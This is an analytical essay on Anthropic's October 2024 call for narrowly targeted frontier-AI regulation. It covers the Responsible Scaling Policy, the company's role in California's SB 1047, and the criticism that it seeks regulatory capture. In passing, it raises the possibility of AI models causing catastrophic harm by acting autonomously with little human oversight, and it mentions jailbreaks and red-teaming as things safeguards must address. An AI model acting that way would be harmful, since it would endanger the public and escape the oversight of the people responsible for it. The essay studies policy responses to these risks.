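# Anthropic's October 2024 case for narrowly targeted regulation of frontier AI

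## What Anthropic published in October 2024, and what led to it

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models, posted a policy statement on its website titled *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act within eighteen months on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. The statement warned that people might misuse such models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or that a model might do great damage by accident or by acting on its own.

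Anthropic wanted a law that would require developers to publish their safety policies and test results, give them some incentive to make those policies work, and burden them with as little else as possible. It offered its own internal rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as a "prototype."

The post names no author and is 2,567 words long, according to Plushcap's index of company blogs (*The case for targeted regulation*, 2024). Much of it is questions and answers for readers who doubt that AI needs regulation or who would regulate it differently. Anthropic addressed it mainly to lawmakers, but also to the AI industry, safety advocates and civil society, and asked them to agree on a framework over the following year. It endorsed no particular bill. No bill was available to endorse at the time, as Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed the most prominent one, SB 1047, on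 29 September.

Anthropic published its case five days before a presidential election. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* recounts that Congress had held nine expert forums on AI without passing a comprehensive law. Federal policy depended on the White House. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and that October it issued an executive order requiring developers of advanced systems to report to the government. A new president could revoke the order without Congress, and Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump had said he wanted to "cancel" it. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) predicted that the aims of the US technology industry and competition with China would weigh heavily on policy whoever won. Anthropic mentioned neither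 candidate. It said a federal law would be ideal, but it doubted that Congress would move fast enough and wanted state law as a backstop.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic first issued the RSP in September 2023. The version in force when the post appeared, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), had taken effect sixteen days earlier, on 15 October. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.0 with *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

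The policy consists largely of if-then commitments. In each one, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development until they are. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a possible compromise between people who expect such abilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The second group gives up little by agreeing, since they expect the promise to require little beyond testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies, now usually called frontier safety frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have one by early 2025.

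In the RSP, the "if" is a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. The "then" is a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL), which Anthropic named after laboratory biosafety levels. The levels start at ASL-1, which is enough for a chess program. All of Anthropic's models in October 2024 operated under ASL-2. From ASL-2 upwards, each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model.

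Anthropic set two thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically speed up AI development, fitting roughly two years of average progress into one year. The second concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cyberattacks, which feature prominently in the October post, had no threshold yet. Anthropic listed them among the abilities it would keep assessing, because it did not think it could say where to set a threshold or what should happen if a model crossed it.

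A model crosses the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but started with no specialist knowledge. The difference is the model's "uplift".

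Anthropic would run full tests whenever a model became notably more capable than the last one to undergo them. That meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms, or six months' worth of improved fine-tuning and prompting. Staff would then map out how an attacker might use the model and try hard to draw the dangerous ability out of it, using versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

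A model that crossed the CBRN threshold had to meet ASL-3's deployment and security standards. For deployment, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to find and fix "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals, before they gave an attacker much advantage. For security, it had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard did not cover foreign state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on this level of security. Before release, it would test the model again to confirm that it did not already need ASL-4, whose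 thresholds Anthropic had not yet written.

If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model that was at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

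Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made all of these decisions internally, then informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its findings and to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were sound. In a footnote, it reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

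Anthropic's first review of its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy found small lapses, such as a set of evaluations finished three days late. The company concluded from them, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), that the policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. Several of the October changes therefore replaced specific testing rules with general aims.

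### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have turned promises of this sort into legal duties. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to expensive adaptations of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from CBRN weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight; and other similarly serious harms.

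Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol" with tests for critical harm. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Releasing a model would have been unlawful if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

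Anthropic helped shape this final text. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) set out its position under the heading "Support if Amended" and declined to support the bill as it then stood. That version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, created a new agency called the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic objected most to this pre-harm enforcement. It argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked and that the state might be wrong about them. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch under the policy had still exposed many ambiguities.

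Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would decide what their protocol contained, but they would have to publish it and be honest about it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The company reasoned that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help plan a terrorist attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning one on a laptop.

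Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, and the legislature passed it two weeks later. The final text included perhaps half of what Anthropic had asked for in its July letter.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties on developers largely confined to harm or imminent threat; injunctions still possible earlier |
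| No Frontier Model Division | Division gone; some of its duties pass to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Quality of the protocol to count in judging "reasonable care" | Included |
| No rule on uniform pricing | Rule gone |
| No duty on cloud providers to check their customers | Duty kept |
| Fifteen days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |
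| Whistleblower protection for the developer's own employees only | Contractors' workers still protected |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the paper that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported it.

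### The letter to Newsom

On 21 August Anthropic wrote again, this time in a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but listed its pros and cons to inform his decision. Press reports treated the letter as an endorsement, which is a fair reading. Waters (2024), in *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, wrote that the company had "announced its support", and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted it among the cautious supporters.

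He put honesty about safety protocols first among the bill's benefits. Some companies had no protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. The bill would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, giving companies a reason to invest in the young science of reducing AI risk.

Most of Amodei's worries concerned the pre-harm enforcement that remained in the bill. One was about audits. The Government Operations Agency could give only non-binding guidance on protocols, but it could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its loosely worded duty of "reasonable care". The apparent danger was that the guidance would become binding in practice through the auditors. Amodei did not expect this to happen but thought the text was ambiguous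 enough to allow it.

Amodei's other worry was the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had answered that point a few days earlier in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He explained that the bar was already high because, under existing California law, courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Amodei thought the burdens would be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

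He then turned to regulation in general, arguing that rapid progress makes rules urgent because serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years. He said the same progress keeps the methods of prevention unsettled, so he favoured rules that could adapt. Prescriptive rules, which state what safeguards or tests a developer must use, could make more sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once best practice had settled as it has in aerospace and car making.

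### From the letter to the post

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate followed a day later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only law might be warranted if it was based on evidence. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the developers of an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and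 that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

Anthropic wrote in the October post that it had been positive about SB 1047 overall, but that the bill was imperfect and had failed to win over enough stakeholders. It was more critical in 2025, when it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, and wrote of "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier effort. For the substance of a future law, Anthropic returned in the October post to the three elements that Amodei, in his letter to Newsom, had called essential to any framework for frontier models. It kept them in the same order, but changed the wording and some of the content.

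Transparency comes first in both, but the October post is more specific. Amodei had left the mechanism open, saying that what mattered was the end result. In October, Anthropic asked that the law require developers to publish a policy like the RSP, including its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also wanted a way to verify that these statements were true.

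The second element is incentives, because a company required only to publish a safety policy could publish a weak one. Amodei had named three candidates: stronger liability for catastrophes, a system of private regulators with a stake in preventing them, and regulation through insurance. Anthropic named none of these in the post, referring only to "a number of possible mechanisms for indirectly incentivizing safe practices" and saying it was unsure which was best. The options it did describe give public officials a larger role. Regulators might identify the dangers a policy must address, specify the standards it must meet, or compare companies' policies and hold to account those that fell obviously below best practice. In July, Anthropic had wanted the state to keep out of the content of safety policies altogether, so the post is more open to official standards than the company had been then,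 though vaguer about liability.

Anthropic renamed the third element from "minimize collateral damage" in the letter to "simplicity and focus" in the post. In both, it warned in nearly the same words that the whole cause would suffer if people came to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules. The post omits the letter's criticism that SB 1047's proponents saw this too late, and adds that any law should be easy to understand and carry out.

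The post also omits Amodei's forecast about prescriptive rules. His two to three years, counted from the letter, would end between August 2026 and August 2027. The post instead includes a deadline for governments of eighteen months from its publication, which ended on 30 April 2026.

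## Anthropic's case for early and limited rules

Anthropic argued in the October post that governments should act soon but do little, two aims that are in tension. The post contains most of its reasons for acting soon, but Anthropic explained its reasons for restraint more fully in its letters about SB 1047 and in Amodei's speeches and interviews. In its strongest form, the whole case has five premises.

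1. AI models gain dangerous abilities as they become more capable in general, and nobody can predict well when a particular one will appear.
2. Safeguards take a long time to develop, so developers have to start before the danger arrives.
3. Some developers will not start in time unless the law gives them a reason to.
4. Nobody yet knows enough about which safeguards work to write them into law.
5. If a disaster comes before any law does, legislators will write one in haste, and it will burden developers without preventing the next disaster.

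If Anthropic's argument is right, governments should soon pass a narrow law. It should require developers to prepare for the risks and show the public how they are doing so, but leave the choice of safeguards mostly to the developers.

To support its claim about dangerous abilities, Anthropic cited a year of rising scores on tests of coding and graduate-level science. Useful and harmful abilities draw largely on the same skills. A model that can repair a large program can also search it for weaknesses, and one that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to a terrorist. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave "relatively small" uplift over existing software and internet tools, but said the uplift was growing rapidly. Three weeks later, Amodei told a conference in San Francisco that current models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious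 risk, according to *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024).

Anthropic's case rests on where the models were heading and how little warning anyone would get. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, Amodei said that models' overall improvement is predictable, but not when they will gain specific skills. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost.

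His example of slow preparation was ASL-3. He wanted to ensure that a released model capable of helping with CBRN weapons would never do so, even when world experts tried to make it, and he said this would take research breakthroughs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and is married to Anthropic's president, made the point more generally in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He noted that AI developers have no past incidents to study, no accident statistics and no proven safety programmes to copy, and that risk management in other industries took decades to mature. Some people conclude that AI development should wait until its risk management matures, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky found both options unappealing given how long the wait could be. He preferred that companies publish rough safety policies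 early and revise them often, as they do with software.

In its July letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Amodei was blunter in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that nobody could trust companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own, and that for some dangers it does not help if three out of five companies are careful and two are not. He also called the lack of a uniform standard unfair to companies that had put in the effort. Anthropic was one of those companies, so it had a commercial interest in such a standard as well as a safety argument for it.

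The case for keeping the law small comes from Anthropic's experience with its own rules. Looking back in June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a company that sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models tends to find that requirements of very little importance can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. A company can correct such a list within weeks, but a legislature cannot. Karnofsky observed that every change to a statute means a new political battle, possibly with a different balance of power from the last one.

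Anthropic gave the least support to its claim about hasty laws. It warned of "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" but cited no example from any industry. Even if the warning is sound, a small law would not stop a frightened legislature from passing a large one after a disaster. But it could make the disaster less likely or leave legislators better informed when they write the next law. Amodei made the second argument in 2026, writing that legislators could later use evidence from disclosure to aim laws precisely at the most worrying risks. On that view, the value of the first law depends on legislators passing a second.

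### A prototype for regulation

In the post, Anthropic described RSPs (its term for any developer's policy of this kind) as a prototype for regulation and said they were not meant to replace it. Amodei had said the same a year earlier in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He called Anthropic's policy a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect, and he did not want governments to copy it into law. Anthropic would learn by using it, other companies would improve on it, and governments could then take the best parts of each policy and build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

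In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford described roughly how aviation safety developed. Companies set internal policies, governments and industry agreed on broad goals, and workable methods became best practice. Governments could then write the practice into law if too few companies followed it or if it proved insufficient. This took decades, Wildeford noted, and Anthropic was asking governments to go through much of the same sequence in eighteen months.

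In the post, Anthropic wanted enforceable law as well as voluntary policies because society would demand reassurance that companies were keeping their promises. Amodei's point about careless competitors is a stronger argument than this one about public confidence. Karnofsky had gone further in September 2024, in the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments. He expected dangerous abilities to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in developers who had promised nothing, and he wanted the law to be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves. He thought it was too early to prescribe particular commitments, but that companies could already be given incentives to write their own.

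Anthropic considered the RSP a suitable prototype because it was proportionate and iterative. Burdensome safeguards applied only to models dangerous enough to need them, and the company kept revising the policy as it learned. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also wrote that it wanted its approach to be "exportable".

Anthropic also claimed three benefits from its first year under the policy.

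The policy had increased investment in computer security and safety evaluations, which companies usually develop only after something has gone wrong. Several teams had to hire more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting its requirements, and safety work became part of product planning. Amodei said in his summit speech that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half.

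The second benefit was more concrete threat models. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what help they would need. These descriptions tend to stay abstract, but a company that must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold has to make them specific enough to test.

Anthropic's third claim was that an RSP encourages openness about security and about measures against misuse. Oddly, it supported this by citing its commitment to document its findings and recommendations internally, which gives outsiders no information. It added that the RSP had produced much of the work Anthropic needed to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House and at the UK summit.

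All of this is Anthropic's account of its own policy. The claims about hiring and planning are plausible, and specific enough for an outsider with access to check, but outsiders had no such access. Anthropic acknowledged a few lines later that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" whether any AI company was following its policy or what its tests had found. That applied to Anthropic as much as to its competitors, which is why transparency comes first among the three requirements.

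### Transparency

Under the first requirement, companies would describe their capability thresholds and safeguards only "at a high level". They would also publish evaluations for each new generation of models, which would build a public record of the risks and the best ways to reduce them. "Some mechanism" would check that all this information was accurate.

The duty to publish evaluations implies a duty to carry them out. At a safety summit hosted by the US government in November 2024, Amodei said explicitly that testing should be mandatory, but that governments needed to be careful how they required it, The Edge Singapore reported. Anthropic had been more protective of company information in 2023, when its comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration proposed some transparency about evaluations, except where publication would compromise intellectual property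 or confidential information (Anthropic, 2023). The October post makes the public record the main purpose of publication, although the phrase "at a high level" still lets companies withhold details.

That phrase also leaves room for companies that have few details to withhold. Suppose two developers, Alder and Brook, train models of similar ability.

Alder publishes a forty-page policy under which a model crosses the biological threshold if science graduates using it complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks much more often than graduates with only a search engine. The policy lists the tests Alder will run and when, the safeguards required before release, and who decides.

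Brook publishes one page, in which it says it will not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and will apply appropriate safeguards if a model approaches that level. With its newest model, Brook publishes the score from a short biology quiz and a one-sentence statement that management considers the risk acceptable.

Both companies comply with a mandate that requires only transparency. Each has published an evaluation and a policy that describes a threshold and safeguards at a high level, and an inspector would find every statement in these documents true.

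Brook faces less legal risk than Alder because it has set no deadlines. If Alder finishes a test three days late, as Anthropic once did, it has broken a published commitment. If the law punishes companies only for misstating or ignoring their own policies, it is safest for them to promise as little as possible, and Alder's lawyers may well recommend a shorter policy next year.

### Incentives

Anthropic's second requirement is aimed at companies like Brook. The post lists three direct options for officials, and Amodei's August letter lists three indirect ones. Each option would affect Brook differently.

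Regulators could name the threat models that every policy must address, under "some standard of reasonableness", and leave the details to companies. Brook would then have to explain how its model might help someone make a biological weapon, how someone might steal its weights, and what it would do about each. One page would probably not be enough for this, though three might be, and someone would have to decide whether the policy was reasonable.

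Regulators could also specify the standards a policy must meet, such as a measurable threshold or a test by outside experts. Brook would fail until it rewrote its policy. This is the surest remedy, but also the closest to the prescriptive rules that Anthropic had opposed in July. If the standard were poor, Alder would have to follow it too, even if its own method were better.

The third direct option is for officials to question companies about their policies, compare the answers, learn what the best ones do, and hold to account any company "obviously operating beneath the bar". Anthropic hoped this would start a "race to the top". It might work well against Brook, whose single page looks bad next to Alder's forty. It would work less well against a company that copied Alder's headings and wrote vague promises under them. It also needs enough companies like Alder to establish what good practice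 is. Anthropic did not say whether holding a company to account meant a public rebuke, a fine or a ban on release.

Under the liability scheme in Anthropic's July letter, the state would not interfere with the content of Brook's policy unless there were an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would compare the policy with best practice, and could treat Alder's policy as evidence of what a careful company does. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". However, Brook could lose no more than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than that.

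Amodei's letter linked to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from competing private organisations. Governments would authorise these organisations to impose requirements and collect fines, and would oversee the market to keep it working in the public interest. Brook would need a regulator willing to accept its single page. It might find one, because the regulators would earn their income from the companies they regulate. Much would therefore depend on how strictly the government controlled which regulators could enter the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts the idea, proposing that private bodies develop technical standards, evaluations and audits that hold developers to "an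 elevated standard of care".

Amodei mentioned insurance but said little more about it. If the law required Brook to insure itself against causing a catastrophe, an insurer could charge it more for having only a one-page safety policy, or refuse to cover it. But to set the price, the insurer would need some idea of how often such catastrophes happen, and the lack of statistics that Karnofsky described would be as much of a problem for insurers as for developers.

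Only the specified standards would be certain to make Brook change its policy before anyone was harmed. Liability might never affect Brook. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain about the exact mechanism but felt strongly that it should be flexible, so that regulators could learn as practice improved. It was "not wedded" to any one approach and wanted a proposal that a critical mass of stakeholders could support. This openness is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it means that two legislators could agree with the post and still disagree about whether Brook may keep its current policy.

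Anthropic later put less weight on this requirement. In July 2025, its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed disclosure by the largest developers as an interim step while others worked out safety standards and evaluation methods. When Amodei recalled in 2026 what had seemed right for 2023 and 2024, he named transparency but not incentives to make safety policies effective.

### Simplicity and focus

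The third requirement limits the other two. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", so it left out deepfakes and child safety, which it said it worked on in other ways. The post covered risks from models trained with a lot of computing power that existing regulation did not address well.

Anthropic was worried about political backlash as well as cost. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei said that if a badly aimed law made a company hire ten lawyers to fill in forms and run tests on something clearly harmless, people there would conclude that the safety risks were nonsense. He predicted a groundswell of opposition within six months or so, and then "a durable consensus against regulation". He gave the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example of a law that was partly good but needlessly burdensome in places. He wanted supporters of AI regulation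 to see badly designed rules as their worst enemy.

Anthropic had objected in July to provisions of SB 1047 that it thought would have this effect. One protected whistleblowers who worked for a developer's contractors, which the company said could include anyone from data labellers to food vendors. It also objected to a requirement that testing procedures be fully precise and reproducible, because policies of this kind were still "wet clay" and strict rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

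The prediction that a clumsy safety law would turn people against safety law in general is hard to test. Amodei offered no example of this happening, and the GDPR was still in force despite complaints about it. The argument is also easy to overuse, since a company can claim that almost any duty it dislikes threatens support for safety regulation. It works best against provisions that do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, such as the uniform pricing rule in the early version of SB 1047. It does little to settle disputes over audits or incident reports, which are about how much a given burden improves safety.

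### Federal law, other countries and the cost to innovation

Anthropic said it preferred a federal law because the rules would be the same across the country, the federal government could draw on its own expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and the United States would be in a stronger position to negotiate with other countries. State law was the company's backstop. Amodei had suggested in August that California could partly make up for its lack of expertise by using the non-binding guidance he expected from the federal AI Safety Institute.

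Anthropic added that a federal law could "pre-empt" state law, meaning it would override state rules on the same subject. It did not say how strong a federal law would have to be to justify this. If Congress passed only a transparency mandate and pre-empted the states, it could override a stricter state law that would have dealt with Brook. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it still preferred federal law to a "patchwork" of state rules, but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached a consensus.

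Anthropic thought its three requirements were simple enough for other countries to use. It expected the overall cost of operating in many countries to fall if governments standardised their rules and recognised one another's, because a developer that had satisfied one government would not have to repeat the same tests for another.

One objection was that regulation would slow innovation and help foreign rivals. Anthropic replied that the burden would fall mainly on dangerous models, because tests would quickly identify models that could not cause a catastrophe, and these would face no further delay. It gave similar answers on open-weight models and on proposals to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Anthropic accepted that there would be some burden and aimed for a large reduction in risk at "a small and manageable cost". It also expected some benefits for developers, since its safety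 research had repeatedly proved useful for AI in general and better security would protect trade secrets from theft.

Anthropic put no figure on the cost. In July it had called its own policy a reasonable burden for any company able to spend more than $100 million on training a model. Publishing a policy and some test results is surely cheap at that scale. But the safeguards that the incentives are supposed to encourage are expensive, judging by Anthropic's own staffing plans for ASL-3 security. A company that responded to a law as Anthropic hoped could therefore spend far more than the law strictly required.

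### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Anthropic asked for a way to verify what companies publish, but did not say who should do the checking or what access they would need. An inspector needs only the records to confirm that Alder reported a test score correctly. But checking whether Alder tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability may require repeating the test on a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

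The American and British AI Safety Institutes and outside auditors were candidates for the job. The institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 under a voluntary agreement, according to The Edge Singapore. Amodei had spoken of auditing regimes at the UK summit, and his August letter listed outside auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on whether enough qualified external auditors emerged. Anthropic's own arrangements remained largely internal. The March 2025 version of the RSP had staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee.

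The October post also does not mention penalties or whistleblower protection. In July, Anthropic had accepted enforcement over missing, ignored or misrepresented policies, with whistleblower protection to help expose such cases. The post does not mention any power to stop a release either, which Anthropic first proposed in detail in 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a framework that includes transparency, independent evaluation and government authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

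Even with an inspector and a fine, a company could avoid a breach by changing its policy first. If Alder's safeguards were not ready for a new model, it could raise the threshold in its policy the week before release, publish the revised policy and still comply. Anthropic wanted developers to revise their policies often, and it proposed no notice period and no duty to explain a change.

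## The case that the proposal asks too much

Many investors, start-up founders and developers of freely downloadable models argued that even the small law Anthropic described would do more harm than good. Few of them were responding to the October post itself. Some of their arguments date from the fight over SB 1047 or earlier, and others from 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic was backing actual bills.

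### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI more than a year before Anthropic's post. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", he said on a podcast, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said they wanted a barrier to keep out anyone without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". He compared this to Prohibition, which earnest reformers wanted for the public good and bootleggers profited from.

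Andreessen also objected on principle. "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips", he tweeted in March 2024, and he had called AI regulation the foundation of a new totalitarianism. According to Hays, Amodei replied at the San Francisco conference, three weeks after the October post, that a brain is just maths too, and so is the whole universe. Amodei's reply rebuts the slogan but doesn't address the underlying worry about giving the state a say over who may run which software. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

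In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounts that Clark had published a short essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups, Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks repeated the charge in June 2026 and remarked on how many people now agreed with him. The newsletter Newcomer called the view cynical and increasingly popular in Silicon Valley.

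Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for lawyers, testers and an auditor, whatever its size. The burden, as a share of revenue, shrinks as a company grows.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent, no exemption | Share spent if the law exempts companies under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
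| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company spends a quarter of its revenue on compliance, while the largest spends a tiny share. The largest may even gain if the law drives out competitors that would have taken more than $5 million of its sales. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the same point about a ten-person start-up and concludes that rules "calibrated to Anthropic's scale" are barriers to entry. This objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because a rule proposed sincerely can still shut out rivals.

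Anthropic replies that its proposals exempt small developers. After Sacks's attack, Clark wrote that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The October 2024 post, however, contains no exemption by company size. In it, Anthropic only hoped that tests would quickly clear harmless models, which helps a small developer only once it has paid for the tests. By 2025 Anthropic was supporting explicit thresholds, and SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

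As the last column of the table shows, an exemption at that level removes the burden from the two smaller companies, and no company the law still covers can lose more than 1 per cent of its revenue. The company with $600 million in revenue, probably the kind of challenger a market leader has most reason to fear, still bears over eighty times the relative burden of the one with $50 billion. But that burden is less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a disclosure law with such a threshold would not keep many competitors out.

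The argument returned in August 2026, by which time Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed prediction hubristic and repeated his charge of capture, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

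Amodei answered at length on X. He thought Silicon Valley was too quick to equate regulation with capture, and compared fair institutions to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were the thresholds in SB 53 and SB 1047, and a testing scheme with lighter tests for models behind the frontier. He slightly overstated how far SB 53 spares smaller companies when he said it exempts them completely, because one that trains a frontier model still has some duties under it. He also said Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. That is hard to reconcile with its July 2024 letter, in which Anthropic considered its own policy a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training.

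Amodei added that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because models improve with more computing power and few companies can afford the most. Sacks still predicted that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that American models would wait for approval while China's did not. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

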